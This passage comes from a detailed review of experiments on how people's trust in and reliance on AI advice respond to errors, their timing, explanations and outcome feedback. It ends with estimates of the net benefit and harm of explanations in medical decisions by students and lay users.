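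The researchers conclude that calibration did not improve with experience. That is plausible, since participants had little to learn from, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't reliably estimate how calibration changed from case to case. Every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations kept trust high.

Ventura and colleagues also compared the effects of the cases and the introduction. The set of cases explained 12.4% of the variation between people in calibration when it was measured using overall trust, 30.6% using case-wise trust and 33.1% using estimated accuracy. The introduction explained a further 1.5%, 3.2% and 3.1%. The researchers infer that participants noticed differences in how good the predictions were.

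The calibration measure could produce much of this result even if participants noticed nothing. Calibration was the distance between a person's rating and the system's performance, and on most of the measures that performance differed between the sets. Suppose everyone rated the system at 70%, whatever they saw. People whose set had nine right predictions out of 15 would rate it 10 points too high, and people whose set had 11 would rate it about 3 points too low. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration.

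The set of cases people saw had almost no effect on their overall trust, explaining 0.2% of the variation. It explained more of the variation in case-wise trust (6.4%) and estimated accuracy (6.8%). The effect on case-wise ratings does not necessarily mean that people detected errors, because the sets also differed in the scores and heatmaps shown.

### Warning users about the system's limits

Each group received one of five introductions to the system before starting. One group saw no example predictions. Three other groups saw two high-confidence predictions, two low-confidence ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also got the warning about small changes to a photograph.

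The warning didn't make people more wary. Average case-wise trust was about 73 out of 100 in the group that got the warning and 67 in the group that saw no examples. People who saw the same mix of examples without the warning averaged about 71, which was not significantly different from either group. The examples, or the longer introduction, may therefore have raised trust more than the warning did. If a company adds a page about its app's limits, users might trust the app more.

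Higher trust could still have been more accurate, so the researchers compared the ratings with six measures of performance, including overall accuracy and the share of melanomas caught. Calibration differed significantly between the group that got the warning and the group without examples on three of the six measures for case-wise trust and on four for estimated accuracy. On overall trust, the two groups no longer differed once the researchers accounted for how readily people trusted AI in general. Ventura and colleagues describe the effects of the warning as inconsistent.

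### Why overall ratings can stay flat

A user's overall rating may stay the same because the user judges individual cases well. Ben, in the example near the start, rates wrong answers far below right ones. If the mix of right and wrong answers stays the same, his average does too, even as he catches more errors. Ana rates every answer the same, so her average would also stay the same. Ventura and colleagues mainly analysed each person's average across the 15 cases, and we can't distinguish users like Ben from users like Ana by their averages.

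Overall ratings are also slow to move because they combine new cases with an existing opinion. A simple way to describe this is:

new rating = (k × old rating + answers that seemed right) ÷ (k + answers seen)

Here k is the number of cases that the old opinion counts for. Suppose someone believes an app is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen 60 cases, so k is 60. They then see 15 predictions, of which 10 are right. If they learn every outcome, their rating falls to 77%. If they miss two of the five errors, 12 predictions seem right and their rating stays at 80%. If they miss all five, it rises to 84%.

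Ratings of individual cases don't have this inertia, because each case brings a new picture and new scores that the user can react to without changing their mind about the system. After an error, they might decide that the photograph is blurry or the mole is unusual. They may be right, but a user who treats every error as a special case will never lower their overall rating.

The type of questionnaire also matters. General trust questionnaires usually ask about several qualities, such as a system's ability, integrity and transparency. A wrong diagnosis is evidence about ability but needn't change anyone's opinion of the system's integrity, so the average over all the items changes less than answers to a question about accuracy would. Averaging across participants can also hide changes. If half raise their ratings by 10 points and half lower theirs by 10, the average stays the same.

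An overall rating that stays flat through a run of errors doesn't prove that users ignored them. To tell whether they did, a researcher needs to know which errors users noticed, how strongly they believed in the system beforehand and what they think it will get right in future.

### What users learn from outcomes

Outcome feedback can raise reliance as well as lower it. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, asked people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants estimated each couple's chances before seeing an AI's prediction, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 800 people and then with 711.

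Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw a chart of which facts mattered most to the AI in general, or which facts had mattered for that particular couple. Within each of these groups, some learned after every revision whether the couple had wanted a second date. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

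Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI say 80% and revises to 60% has moved halfway, a score of 0.5.

Feedback raised reliance by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The two kinds of explanation raised it by between 0.09 and 0.15, and most of these effects were not significant in either experiment alone. But all four estimates are positive, and explanations did increase reliance when the two experiments were combined, so the results suggest a small effect, although Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations led to no robust improvement in trust. They also found no sign that explanations changed the effect of feedback.

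Feedback raised reliance because it showed participants that the AI was better than most of them. It helped them less in telling good advice from bad. Among people who saw no explanations, revising made the estimate more accurate in 57% of cases with or without feedback, and less accurate in 23% of cases with feedback and 21% without. Feedback mainly made the changes larger. When an estimate improved, the error shrank by an average of 43% with feedback and 31% without. When it got worse, the error grew by 72% with feedback and 62% without.

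After the AI's advice made a participant's estimate worse, they relied on it less when judging the next couple, but only if they had learned the outcome. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Even though the speed-dating AI was mostly helpful and gave a number instead of an argument, the result matches Jones and colleagues' finding that errors affected later reliance only when participants learned the correct answers.

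### Slow recovery after confident errors

An AI may make several bad mistakes and then work normally again, perhaps because its maker has fixed a fault. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested what users do next in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score and no explanation. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

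Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence score was informative. Right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. Someone who used the scores as well as possible would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly, by a calculation from these ranges. After the first 10 answers, some participants saw a run of wrong answers with confidence scores of 70% or more. The AI then went back to normal. These are the results for groups that saw different numbers of confident errors:

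| Confident errors | Average bet, last 20 answers (cents) | Judged correctly, last 20 answers (%) | Winnings from the 19th answer on (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 92 | 207 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 88 | 188 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 82 | 193 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 90 | 158 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 86 | 147 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 84 | 118 |

One confident error did not significantly reduce people's bets, but three or more did. After five errors, participants were still betting about 1.5 cents less than the control group at the end of the session, at least 25 answers later. By then, their judgements of whether the AI was right had almost recovered, but they were less willing to bet on it, so they won less.

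The paper also reports that people who saw five confident errors judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89% in the control group. Much of this gap probably comes from the five misleading answers, since the two groups differed by only two points on the last 20.

The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because participants could also bet that it was wrong. A low bet means a participant was unsure of their own judgement, which depended mostly on the confidence score. They may have lost faith in the score more than in the answers. Right answers given with low confidence also damaged trust, though less than wrong answers given with high confidence.

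When the AI made confident errors only on maths questions or only on trivia, participants' bets fell by 0.94 cents for that kind of question and 0.53 cents for the other. Participants seem to have lowered their opinion of the whole system, but more for the topic where it had failed. An overall rating would have missed this difference.

Comparing these results with the experiments on the always-wrong advisor makes it hard to say whether people react too much or too little to errors. In both, people who learned about a run of errors relied on the AI somewhat less but didn't abandon it. Dhuliawala and colleagues had the AI return to normal, so the lasting caution looked excessive, whereas the advisor in Experiment 1 had given no sign of improving, so the remaining reliance looked naive. Users can't know at the time whether a run of errors is over. Algorithm aversion and automation bias may sometimes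 be names for the same moderate reaction, judged differently because of how the system behaved afterwards.

### Designing a test around a run of errors

None of these studies fully tests whether later errors correct competence ratings that explanations have raised. Ahn and colleagues varied explanations and feedback, but they used a mostly helpful AI and measured reliance. The experiment with hints and conversations varied almost all the factors needed for such a test, but its advisor tried to deceive people, and participants rated it only at the end.

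A better test would use real errors from an ordinary system. Everyone would see the same answers in the same order, including a run of wrong ones. A random half would see explanations, and a random half of each group would learn the correct answer after every question. Before any correct answer is shown, participants would say whether they accept the system's answer and how likely it is to be right. Their replies would show which errors they could catch without being told the correct answer.

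Participants would also predict how many of the next ten answers the system will get right, once before the first answer, once after the run of errors and once at the end. If explanations protect the system's reputation, these predictions should fall less in the group that sees explanations, even though both groups see the same errors. That group may start with higher predictions, which leaves more room for a drop, so researchers should also compare the final predictions with the system's actual accuracy.

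The test should finish with the same set of questions for everyone, half of which the AI answers correctly. How much people rely on the AI for a single final question depends heavily on how sure they already are, as the jump from 35% to 61% in Experiment 1 suggests. A set of questions at several levels of confidence would avoid this problem and give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

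Such a test would need many participants. If each person makes one final decision, a test with 50 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference of 10 points, such as the gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3, would take about 390 people per group. Showing that explanations change the effect of errors by 10 points would take about 780 people in each of four groups. Asking each person for several final decisions would reduce these numbers somewhat.

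## Checking whether the timing of an error, or an explanation attached to it, changes the reaction

Errors lower ratings and reliance mainly when users find out about them. The size of the drop might also depend on when the errors occur and whether the system explains its wrong answers.

The updating rule in the last section leaves no room for timing. It counts right and wrong answers and ignores their order, so an error in the first minute costs the system as much as one in the last. Real people may give more weight to early answers, which psychologists call a primacy effect, or to late ones, which they call a recency effect. A recency effect doesn't require any unusual bias. It appears whenever people move their opinion by a fixed fraction after each answer:

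new rating = old rating + s × (latest result − old rating)

A right answer counts as 100, a wrong one counts as 0, and s is the fraction of the way the rating moves toward each new answer's score. If s is 0.1, one error among 14 answers lowers the final rating by 10 points when it comes last, but by only about 2.5 points when it comes first, because the 13 later answers reduce its effect. A primacy effect, in which earlier answers matter more, requires a different habit, such as no longer looking closely after forming an opinion.

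### Experts and novices looking at insects

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) analysed ratings from 111 people who looked at 40 photographs of insects and similar animals. Each photograph came with a name and a heatmap. An entomologist had written the names, 19 right and 21 wrong, and had made the heatmaps by colouring the parts she would use to identify each animal, but the study presented both as an AI's output. Some participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. All of them rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

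Fifty-five of the participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the other 56 knew little or nothing about it. Most of these novices were computing students, so they may have had some training in AI.

The order of the right and wrong names made a large difference to the experts' average trust but no significant difference to the novices'. The experts' gap isn't evidence of bias, because an observer who rated the system purely on its record so far would also produce one. That observer would average about 80 out of 100 across the eight ratings if the right names came first, and about 17 if the wrong names did.

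The final accuracy estimates are better evidence, since by then everyone had seen the same 40 names. Experts who saw the correct names first gave significantly higher estimates than experts who saw the wrong ones first. Of the 27 in the second group, 11 said they had distrusted the system throughout and five said their trust had fallen, although the last 19 names were all correct. One noticed the improvement but wrote that the early mistakes "were too scandalous". On a separate trust questionnaire, however, the effect of order across experts and novices just missed significance (p = .055).

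The novices overestimated the system's accuracy whether they saw the right names or the wrong ones first. Seeing 21 wrong names in a row after the right ones did not change their trust significantly more or less than seeing the names in the reverse order. The heatmaps can't have helped them much to spot the errors, because the colouring looked as sensible for wrong names as for right ones. But everyone saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmaps made the novices more trusting.

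### Strengths first or weaknesses first

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied behaviour rather than trust. Their participants used a system that recognises what happens in videos, and saw either its strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the weaknesses first relied less on the system and more on themselves, and made fewer mistakes than those who saw the strengths first, but they underestimated what the system could do.

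*User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) reviews other experiments with similar results. In one, Tolmeijer and colleagues gave people accurate or inaccurate advice on finding a house, and first impressions again mattered. A first impression can also form before the system has answered anything. In Chu and colleagues' own experiment, users of an interview trainer who were told its AI was advanced agreed with its feedback more than users who were told it was basic.

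### A severe error at the end

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant saw a classifier label 14 images. The classifier either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image at the start, at the end or at a random point. Earlier volunteers had judged which false alarms would be severe. Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5, after the last image.

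Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Averaged over both levels of severity, trust differed little between an error at the start (3.11) and one at the end (3.01). Severity alone also had a small effect. The paper reports that it accounted for 4% of the variation in trust, but the paper's test statistic implies about 1%.

Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors reduce trust the most, especially in the military setting, where a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. But they do not list a significant difference between a severe error at the end and one at the start, which is the comparison that isolates timing. With about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference. When the researchers excluded the groups that saw no error,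 timing still had a significant effect (p = .047), but its interaction with severity was no longer significant (p = .08).

They also worry that a company could manipulate trust by ending sessions on correct answers. This is possible in principle, but their results don't establish that the company would gain much by moving the same error from the end of a session to the beginning.

### Two larger experiments

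*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 713 people in total, that found very little effect of order. People saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly found a face. The AI's explanation was a blue box showing where it had looked. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face.

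In the first experiment, 359 people each saw the same 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. Halfway through, the AI improved from 40% right to 80% for one group and fell from 80% to 40% for another, while for a third it stayed at 60%. Afterwards participants rated the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness on a 7-point scale. The average ratings were 3.06 for the improving AI, 3.13 for the worsening one and 3.11 for the steady one.

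This is stronger evidence than most non-significant results, because the standard deviations imply that the true difference in ratings between the improving and worsening AI probably lies between −0.2 and 0.3 points. A large effect on ratings is therefore unlikely in this task. But when the face was hard to find and the AI's box was wrong, people's final box overlapped the AI's by 19% if they had seen most of the errors early and by 24% otherwise. Early errors seem to have made people a little more careful without changing how they rated the AI.

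The second experiment had two sessions, and participants believed that the researchers had updated the AI in between. Its accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and in the second it was 60% for everyone. The final ratings were again almost equal, at 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34. Across both sessions, the AI's accuracy was 50% in the first group and 70% in the third, so participants apparently didn't base their final ratings on everything they had seen. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants reset their expectations after the update. If so, a company that announces an improved version might escape the reputation of the old one, even if it hasn't fixed anything.

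### What might explain the conflict

| Experiment | Errors | When people gave ratings | Effect of order on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 21 of 40, all first or all last | Eight times, and at the end | Clear for experts, not detected for novices |
| Threats and harmful posts | 1 of 14 | Once, at the end | Lowest after a severe late error |
| Blurred faces, one session | 16 of 40, mostly early or mostly late | Once, at the end | Not detected |

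People seem to need to notice the errors for an order effect to occur, because someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't tell whether the errors came early or late. This would explain why the insect novices showed no order effect, but not why the people who saw blurred faces showed none, since they mostly spotted the errors. Their boxes overlapped the AI's by 80% when it was right and by 18% when it was wrong.

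The insect experiment also used a much more extreme order. Its experts saw either 19 right names in a row or 21 wrong ones, whereas the face-finding AI never fell below 40% accuracy over half a session. People may forgive a bad start if the system gets some answers right during it. The experts also rated their trust eight times, which may have committed them to their early opinions more than a single rating at the end would have.

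The tasks gave people different reasons to keep checking. In the face experiments, they had to look at every picture and could correct each mistake by moving a box. In the video experiment, as Pesenti and colleagues point out, people chose what to inspect and couldn't correct the system. Someone who decides early that a system is good may then inspect less of its work and miss the evidence that would change their mind.

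The timing of the rating may matter as much as the timing of the error. Freel and colleagues' participants who saw a late error rated the system while it was still fresh in their minds. Chu and colleagues describe another study in which early errors reduced reliance for a long time and late errors reduced it only briefly. If this is typical, researchers will find a recency effect when they ask straight after a late error and a primacy effect when they follow people for longer. Repeating Freel and colleagues' study with a second rating the next day would help to settle this.

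None of these experiments varied the task, how extreme the order of errors was, and the time of the rating together, so these reasons remain guesses. The person with the mole app is more like the insect novices than the entomologists, and for lay users the order of errors probably matters less than whether they find out about the errors at all.

### Explaining scores that are too low

An explanation might make an error easier to notice or more convincing. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this with a hiring task in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. They published the study in 2026 but collected the data in August and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

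The 218 participants judged six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score for suitability, from 0% to 100%, and then gave their own score. The algorithm's score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Participants saw the accurate scores in one block and the low scores in another, in random order. About 40% of participants said they had experience of choosing applicants, so not all of them were lay users in this field, but taking this experience into account did not change the main results.

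Half the participants also saw a bar chart with every score, showing how five things had raised or lowered it: work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English. When the score was too low, the researchers lowered the bars too. One applicant had an above-average grade, fluent English and expert Office skills, but the chart showed the grade as a strong negative, the English as a negative and the Office skills as only a slight positive. The researchers hoped that participants would compare the chart with the CV and see that something was wrong.

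Explanations kept participants' judgements closer to the scores that were too low, but made little difference when the scores were accurate. The published correlations imply that judgements moved about 3 points closer to the wrong scores and about 1 point closer to the accurate ones.

This effect is small. People strayed from the wrong scores by an average of 27 points, so they overruled the algorithm a good deal with or without a chart. The contrast between wrong and accurate scores is also less striking than it seems, because people were already within about 15 points of the accurate scores, which left less distance for an explanation to close. Explanations closed about 10% of the distance for wrong scores and 6% for accurate ones. A mild general pull towards the algorithm's scores could produce both figures.

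The researchers predicted that explanations would expose the errors, though they also said in advance that explanations might convince people instead. In an exploratory analysis, they found the opposite of their prediction. The paper also overstates how certain the result is, giving a p-value below .001 for the difference between wrong and accurate scores when the printed test statistic corresponds to about .007. The result is still statistically significant, but it needs repeating.

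The study took each applicant's true suitability to be the average opinion of six graduate students in work psychology, so a participant who disagreed with an "accurate" score may have had a good reason.

### Surprise, and ratings that stayed the same

Hunsicker and colleagues thought that an error lowers trust by violating expectations. After each applicant, participants said how far the algorithm had returned a value they expected. These are the averages for everyone, with and without explanations:

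| Measure | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the score (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Distance from the algorithm's score (points) | 14.7 | 26.9 |

In the researchers' statistical model, surprise accounted for all of the effect of wrong scores on trust and competence ratings, but only about 43% of their effect on behaviour. The researchers suggest that anchoring explains some of the rest, meaning that people who see a low number start from it and adjust too little, whether or not it surprised them.

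The model can't prove that surprise causes distrust, because participants reported both on the same page, just after giving their own score. Someone who had already rejected the algorithm's score would naturally say they hadn't expected it. Only an experiment that changed people's expectations beforehand could show which comes first.

Explanations did not make the wrong scores more surprising or raise competence ratings, but they did increase people's feeling that they understood the algorithm, from 2.58 to 3.04. This is evidence against the idea that people rate a system as more competent because they feel they understand it.

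Explanations did raise competence ratings for wrong answers in the grayscale experiment, perhaps because those answers made a worse impression without an explanation. The wrong scores in the hiring study were less obviously wrong, and participants rated their accuracy at 2.51 on a 5-point scale, compared with 2.72 for the accurate scores. The hiring study still shows that explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice while competence ratings stay the same, so a company that tracks only ratings would miss the increase.

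### Telling users why a system makes mistakes

The charts in the hiring study explained individual scores, but a designer could instead explain the system's mistakes. Chu and colleagues describe an influential experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which people searched images for objects with help from a simulated aid. Participants quickly lost trust in the aid when they saw it make mistakes, but explaining why it might make them prevented this loss of trust. Dzindolet and colleagues warned that the extra trust may not have been deserved.

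Whether a milder reaction to an explained error is deserved depends on how well the explanation helps users predict other errors. Suppose the mole app is right about 90% of moles on clear skin and 40% of moles under hair, and 40% of users' moles are under hair, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A user who learns that the app is less accurate under hair should keep trusting it on clear skin and stop trusting it under hair. Their overall rating might not fall after an error on a mole under hair, but they would still be making better decisions.

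But the same explanation could also work as an excuse. If the user thinks "that one was only the hair" and keeps using the app for hairy moles, the explanation has preserved the app's reputation but left the user exposed to the same error. A single overall trust rating would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask about moles with and without hair separately and check which advice people follow.

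### Explanations that are themselves wrong

In the studies described so far, an explanation accompanied a wrong answer. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) instead paired wrong explanations with correct behaviour. Its 232 participants watched videos of a simulated self-driving car that always drove properly. Spoken messages and a dashboard display gave explanations of what the car was doing and why. Each participant saw nine situations, each with three different explanations.

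In one situation, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the accurate explanation gave that action and reason. A second explanation correctly described the car as braking but gave a cyclist as the reason. A third was wrong about both, describing the car as merging right because of a cyclist. Participants rated their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving ability from 0 to 10. They also said whether they would rather rely on the car or take control.

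| Explanation | Satisfaction | Confidence in driving | Would rely on the car (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6.38 | 5.16 | 36.5 |
| Wrong reason | 3.13 | 3.68 | 24.3 |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.20 | 2.84 | 16.0 |

Confidence in the driving fell by more than two points, although the driving never changed. It fell by almost another half point when the action the car announced would have caused an accident.

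This reaction may be reasonable, although Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising because people had seen the car drive well. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may do something dangerous next time, and a car that announces a merge while braking has a fault somewhere. Passengers can't know that the fault affects only the display. "Driving ability" also covers more than the 10 to 30 seconds of driving in the video.

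Participants saw three versions of the same scene in which only the explanation changed, and being able to compare them probably made the differences larger. The sample was also young, with an average age of 23.6. Most importantly, nobody saw the car drive without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether an accurate explanation makes people more confident in the car than no explanation does, or whether a wrong one is worse than none.

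Even so, the results show that an explanation can damage a system's reputation when people can easily see that it is wrong. A passenger can see that there is no cyclist by looking through the windscreen, whereas a recruiter has to compare five bars with a CV. This may be why the faulty charts in the hiring study did no visible harm to the algorithm's reputation. The studies also differ in that the car behaved correctly and the hiring algorithm did not.

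### The experiments closest to a full test

The hiring study comes closest to the full test described in the last section, which compares ratings before and after a run of errors, with and without explanations. Its participants rated the algorithm's competence after each block, and half of them saw no explanations. Those who happened to see the accurate scores first therefore rated the algorithm both before and after a run of errors.

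The published analysis combines people who saw the errors second with people who saw them first, whose second rating measures recovery rather than the reaction to later errors. Across both orders, competence ratings were 0.18 points lower for the wrong scores, and explanations did not detectably change this. But the study was too small to rule out an important effect. If explanations halved the drop, it would be about 0.24 points without them and 0.12 with them. Based on a calculation from the published figures, a study would need about 560 people per group to detect that difference reliably, and this one had about 109. Participants also got no feedback on outcomes, so a small drop was to be expected.

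Maehigashi and colleagues ran a similar study. In their main experiment, 209 people in Japan judged 50 pictures with help from an imperfect AI, deciding either whether a body was obese or whether a face looked drowsy. Some saw heatmaps that earlier volunteers had found easy to interpret, some saw harder ones, and some saw none. After every ten pictures, they rated how well words such as "competent", "skilled" and "capable" described the AI. On the harder task, judging drowsiness, simply showing a heatmap lowered trust, while heatmaps that were easier to interpret raised it.

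The researchers showed the pictures in random order rather than planning runs of errors, so some people saw more errors than others in a given set of ten. They included the number of errors in their statistical model as a separate influence on trust. They did not report whether heatmaps changed how strongly trust responded to errors, which a full test would need to show. They also analyzed each person's five sets of ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

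Other experiments cover only part of this question. The video experiment from 2021 had groups with and without explanations and varied whether weaknesses came early or late, but its main results concern the order of errors, not whether explanations soften their effect. According to Chu and colleagues, it also found that explanations can make people overconfident in their understanding of the system. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* followed trust through a repeated legal task and varied both the AI's accuracy and whether its explanations were human-like. Both groups got explanations, so the study can't show how either style compares with no explanation.

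Data that researchers have already collected may provide some of this evidence. Hunsicker and colleagues could compare how far competence ratings fell with and without explanations, using only the people who saw the accurate scores first. That would leave about 55 people per group, which is too few to be conclusive but enough for a first estimate that a larger study could check. Maehigashi and colleagues could test whether ratings fell less after a bad set of ten pictures when people had heatmaps.

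## Estimating the harm in high-stakes decisions

In the hiring study, explanations moved people's judgements about 3 points closer to scores that were too low. The harm from such a shift depends on how often the system is wrong, what people would have done without the explanation, and how serious the mistakes are.

### From reliance to harm

Explanations often make people follow more right advice as well as more wrong advice, so an estimate of harm has to include both effects:

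net benefit per decision = p × G × value of a success − (1 − p) × L × cost of an error

Here p is the share of the system's answers that are right. G is how much an explanation raises people's accuracy when the system is right, and L is how much it lowers their accuracy when the system is wrong. If a success is worth as much as an error costs, an explanation does no net good or harm when p equals:

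break-even accuracy = L ÷ (G + L)

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised agreement with the AI's right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with its wrong answers by 4.6. Each question had only two possible answers, so these figures equal G and L, and the break-even accuracy is about 29%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations can therefore make people more accurate overall even if they also lead people to accept more wrong answers.

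### Medical students advised by an AI

The most detailed figures for a high-stakes task come from a working paper, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It reports an experiment with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. The students were in their fourth to sixth years, so they were not lay users. On their own, they answered 61.7% of the test questions correctly.

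Each student then worked through 15 cases with advice from GPT-4o, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The students were choosing treatments, although Khanna and colleagues call the decisions diagnoses. In one case, they had to pick the best of five drugs to lower the blood fats of a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack. GPT-4o got 73.4% of the full bank of 817 cases right. About half the students saw its medical reasoning as well as its advice.

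Students divided 100 percentage points among the five options, before and after seeing the advice, and earned the most on average by reporting what they really believed. Accuracy here means the share of points that a student put on the right option:

| AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
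| Wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |

With an AI that is right 73.4% of the time, explanations therefore raise accuracy by about 3.3 points (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9). They would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 44% of the time.

The later version's figures, a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9, are safer to use than the smaller ones in the abstract of *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated and apparently earlier draft on the same experiment. The abstract gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would mean a net gain of only 1.9 points and a break-even accuracy of 52%. But the draft's own results table matches the later version, and the draft's stated net gain of 3.2 points doesn't fit the abstract's figures.

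### When errors cost more than successes are worth

A wrong drug can do more harm than the right one does good, so counting errors and successes equally may overstate the benefit of explanations. The table below uses the students' results to show how much greater the harm from an extra error would have to be than the benefit from an extra success for explanations to do net harm.

| AI's accuracy (%) | Net change in students' accuracy (points) | Explanations do net harm if an error costs more than |
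|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.4 | 0.9 times the value of a success |
| 60 | +1.8 | 1.9 times |
| 73.4 | +3.3 | 3.5 times |
| 90 | +5.2 | 12 times |
| 95 | +5.7 | 24 times |

These figures are imprecise. The true loss when the AI is wrong could plausibly be from 1.8 to 8.0 points. That range alone would put GPT-4o's cost ratio between about 2 and 9, and the break-even accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 16 points.

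Every row except the one for 73.4% is also based on the assumption that explanations have the same two effects whatever the AI's accuracy, which may be false. People may already follow a very accurate AI without explanations, so explanations would help less. A better AI may also make subtler mistakes, with explanations that are harder to fault.

The effects varied even among the students. For the quarter who were least accurate before seeing the advice, explanations added 5.2 points when the AI was right and removed 2.6 when it was wrong, which gives a break-even accuracy of 33%. For the most accurate quarter, explanations added 4.2 points and removed 10.0, which raises the break-even accuracy to 70%. With this AI, explanations gave the most accurate students almost no net benefit.

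The best students lost more accuracy because they more often started with the right answer. When students started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, explanations lowered their accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%. When both the student and the AI were wrong, accuracy fell only from 4.9% to 3.6%.

Khanna and colleagues also showed some students a single recommendation and others the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the first group and 6.6 points in the second. The researchers conclude that adding probabilities increases the harm, but the difference between the two drops is about the size of its standard error. Among students who saw explanations of wrong advice, those who also saw probabilities were still more accurate (11.6% versus 7.3%), perhaps because the second choice was sometimes right.

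### How much the students overrated the AI

Khanna and colleagues estimated how accurate each student thought the AI was from how far the student moved towards its advice. When the AI was right, students who saw explanations behaved as if it were 88.2% accurate, about 15 points above its true accuracy. Students who saw no explanations behaved as if it were 83.9% accurate, so explanations account for only 4.3 of the roughly 15 points.

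When the advice was wrong, students treated the AI as 79.2% accurate with explanations and 75.8% accurate without. Averaged over right and wrong advice, the figures were about 86% and 82%. Both averages were consistent with the instructions, which said only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%. These figures come from students' behaviour, and students might have given different numbers if asked to rate the AI.

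### Putting a price on it

Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining every AI diagnosis would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, assuming 500 million diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. But 3.3% of 500 million is 16.5 million errors, which at $11,000 each comes to about $182 billion, a hundred times their estimate.

Even the corrected figure isn't a good estimate of harm or benefit. It counts a rise of a few points in belief in the right answer as if it were errors avoided, and it weights missing a cancer the same as using a cream unnecessarily.

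The researchers also claim that explaining only to the less competent half of users would be worth 43% more than explaining to everyone. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.7 points in that half. But they apply those 4.7 points to all 500 million diagnoses, although half the users would see no explanations. The average gain across all users is a little over 2 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining to everyone.

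### What a lay person has to lose

Like the least accurate students, lay users rarely know the answer to a medical question, so a misleading explanation can change few right answers to wrong ones. Counting those changes can understate the harm, because it compares the explanation with the user's own guess. The person with the mole could see a doctor instead of guessing, and a misleading explanation could lead them to skip that visit.

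Suppose 10,000 people each check one mole with the app, and 100 of the moles are melanomas. The app wrongly clears 20 of the melanomas and rightly clears 8,000 of the harmless moles. Without an explanation, 60% of people whose moles are cleared skip the doctor, and with an explanation, 70% do. The explanation therefore leads 800 more people with harmless moles and two more people with melanoma to skip the doctor.

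In this example, the explanation improves 800 decisions and worsens two, but it does net harm if missing one melanoma is worse than 400 unnecessary visits. If a visit costs $100, that threshold is $40,000 per missed melanoma, and many people would put the cost far higher.

This assumes that people with alarming results see a doctor anyway. If some of them wouldn't, and an explanation persuaded another 10% to go, it would send eight more people with melanoma to a doctor, four times as many as it kept away. It would also add 190 unnecessary visits. A company testing the app therefore needs to measure reliance on reassuring and alarming results separately, because an average over both could hide the two people with melanoma whom the explanation kept from seeing a doctor.

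### Experiments on lay medical advice

Evidence on lay people is more limited than on medical students, and some of it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. For example, the survey by Sayres and colleagues shows that an AI skin tool helped consumers name their condition, but it doesn't show what explanations added.

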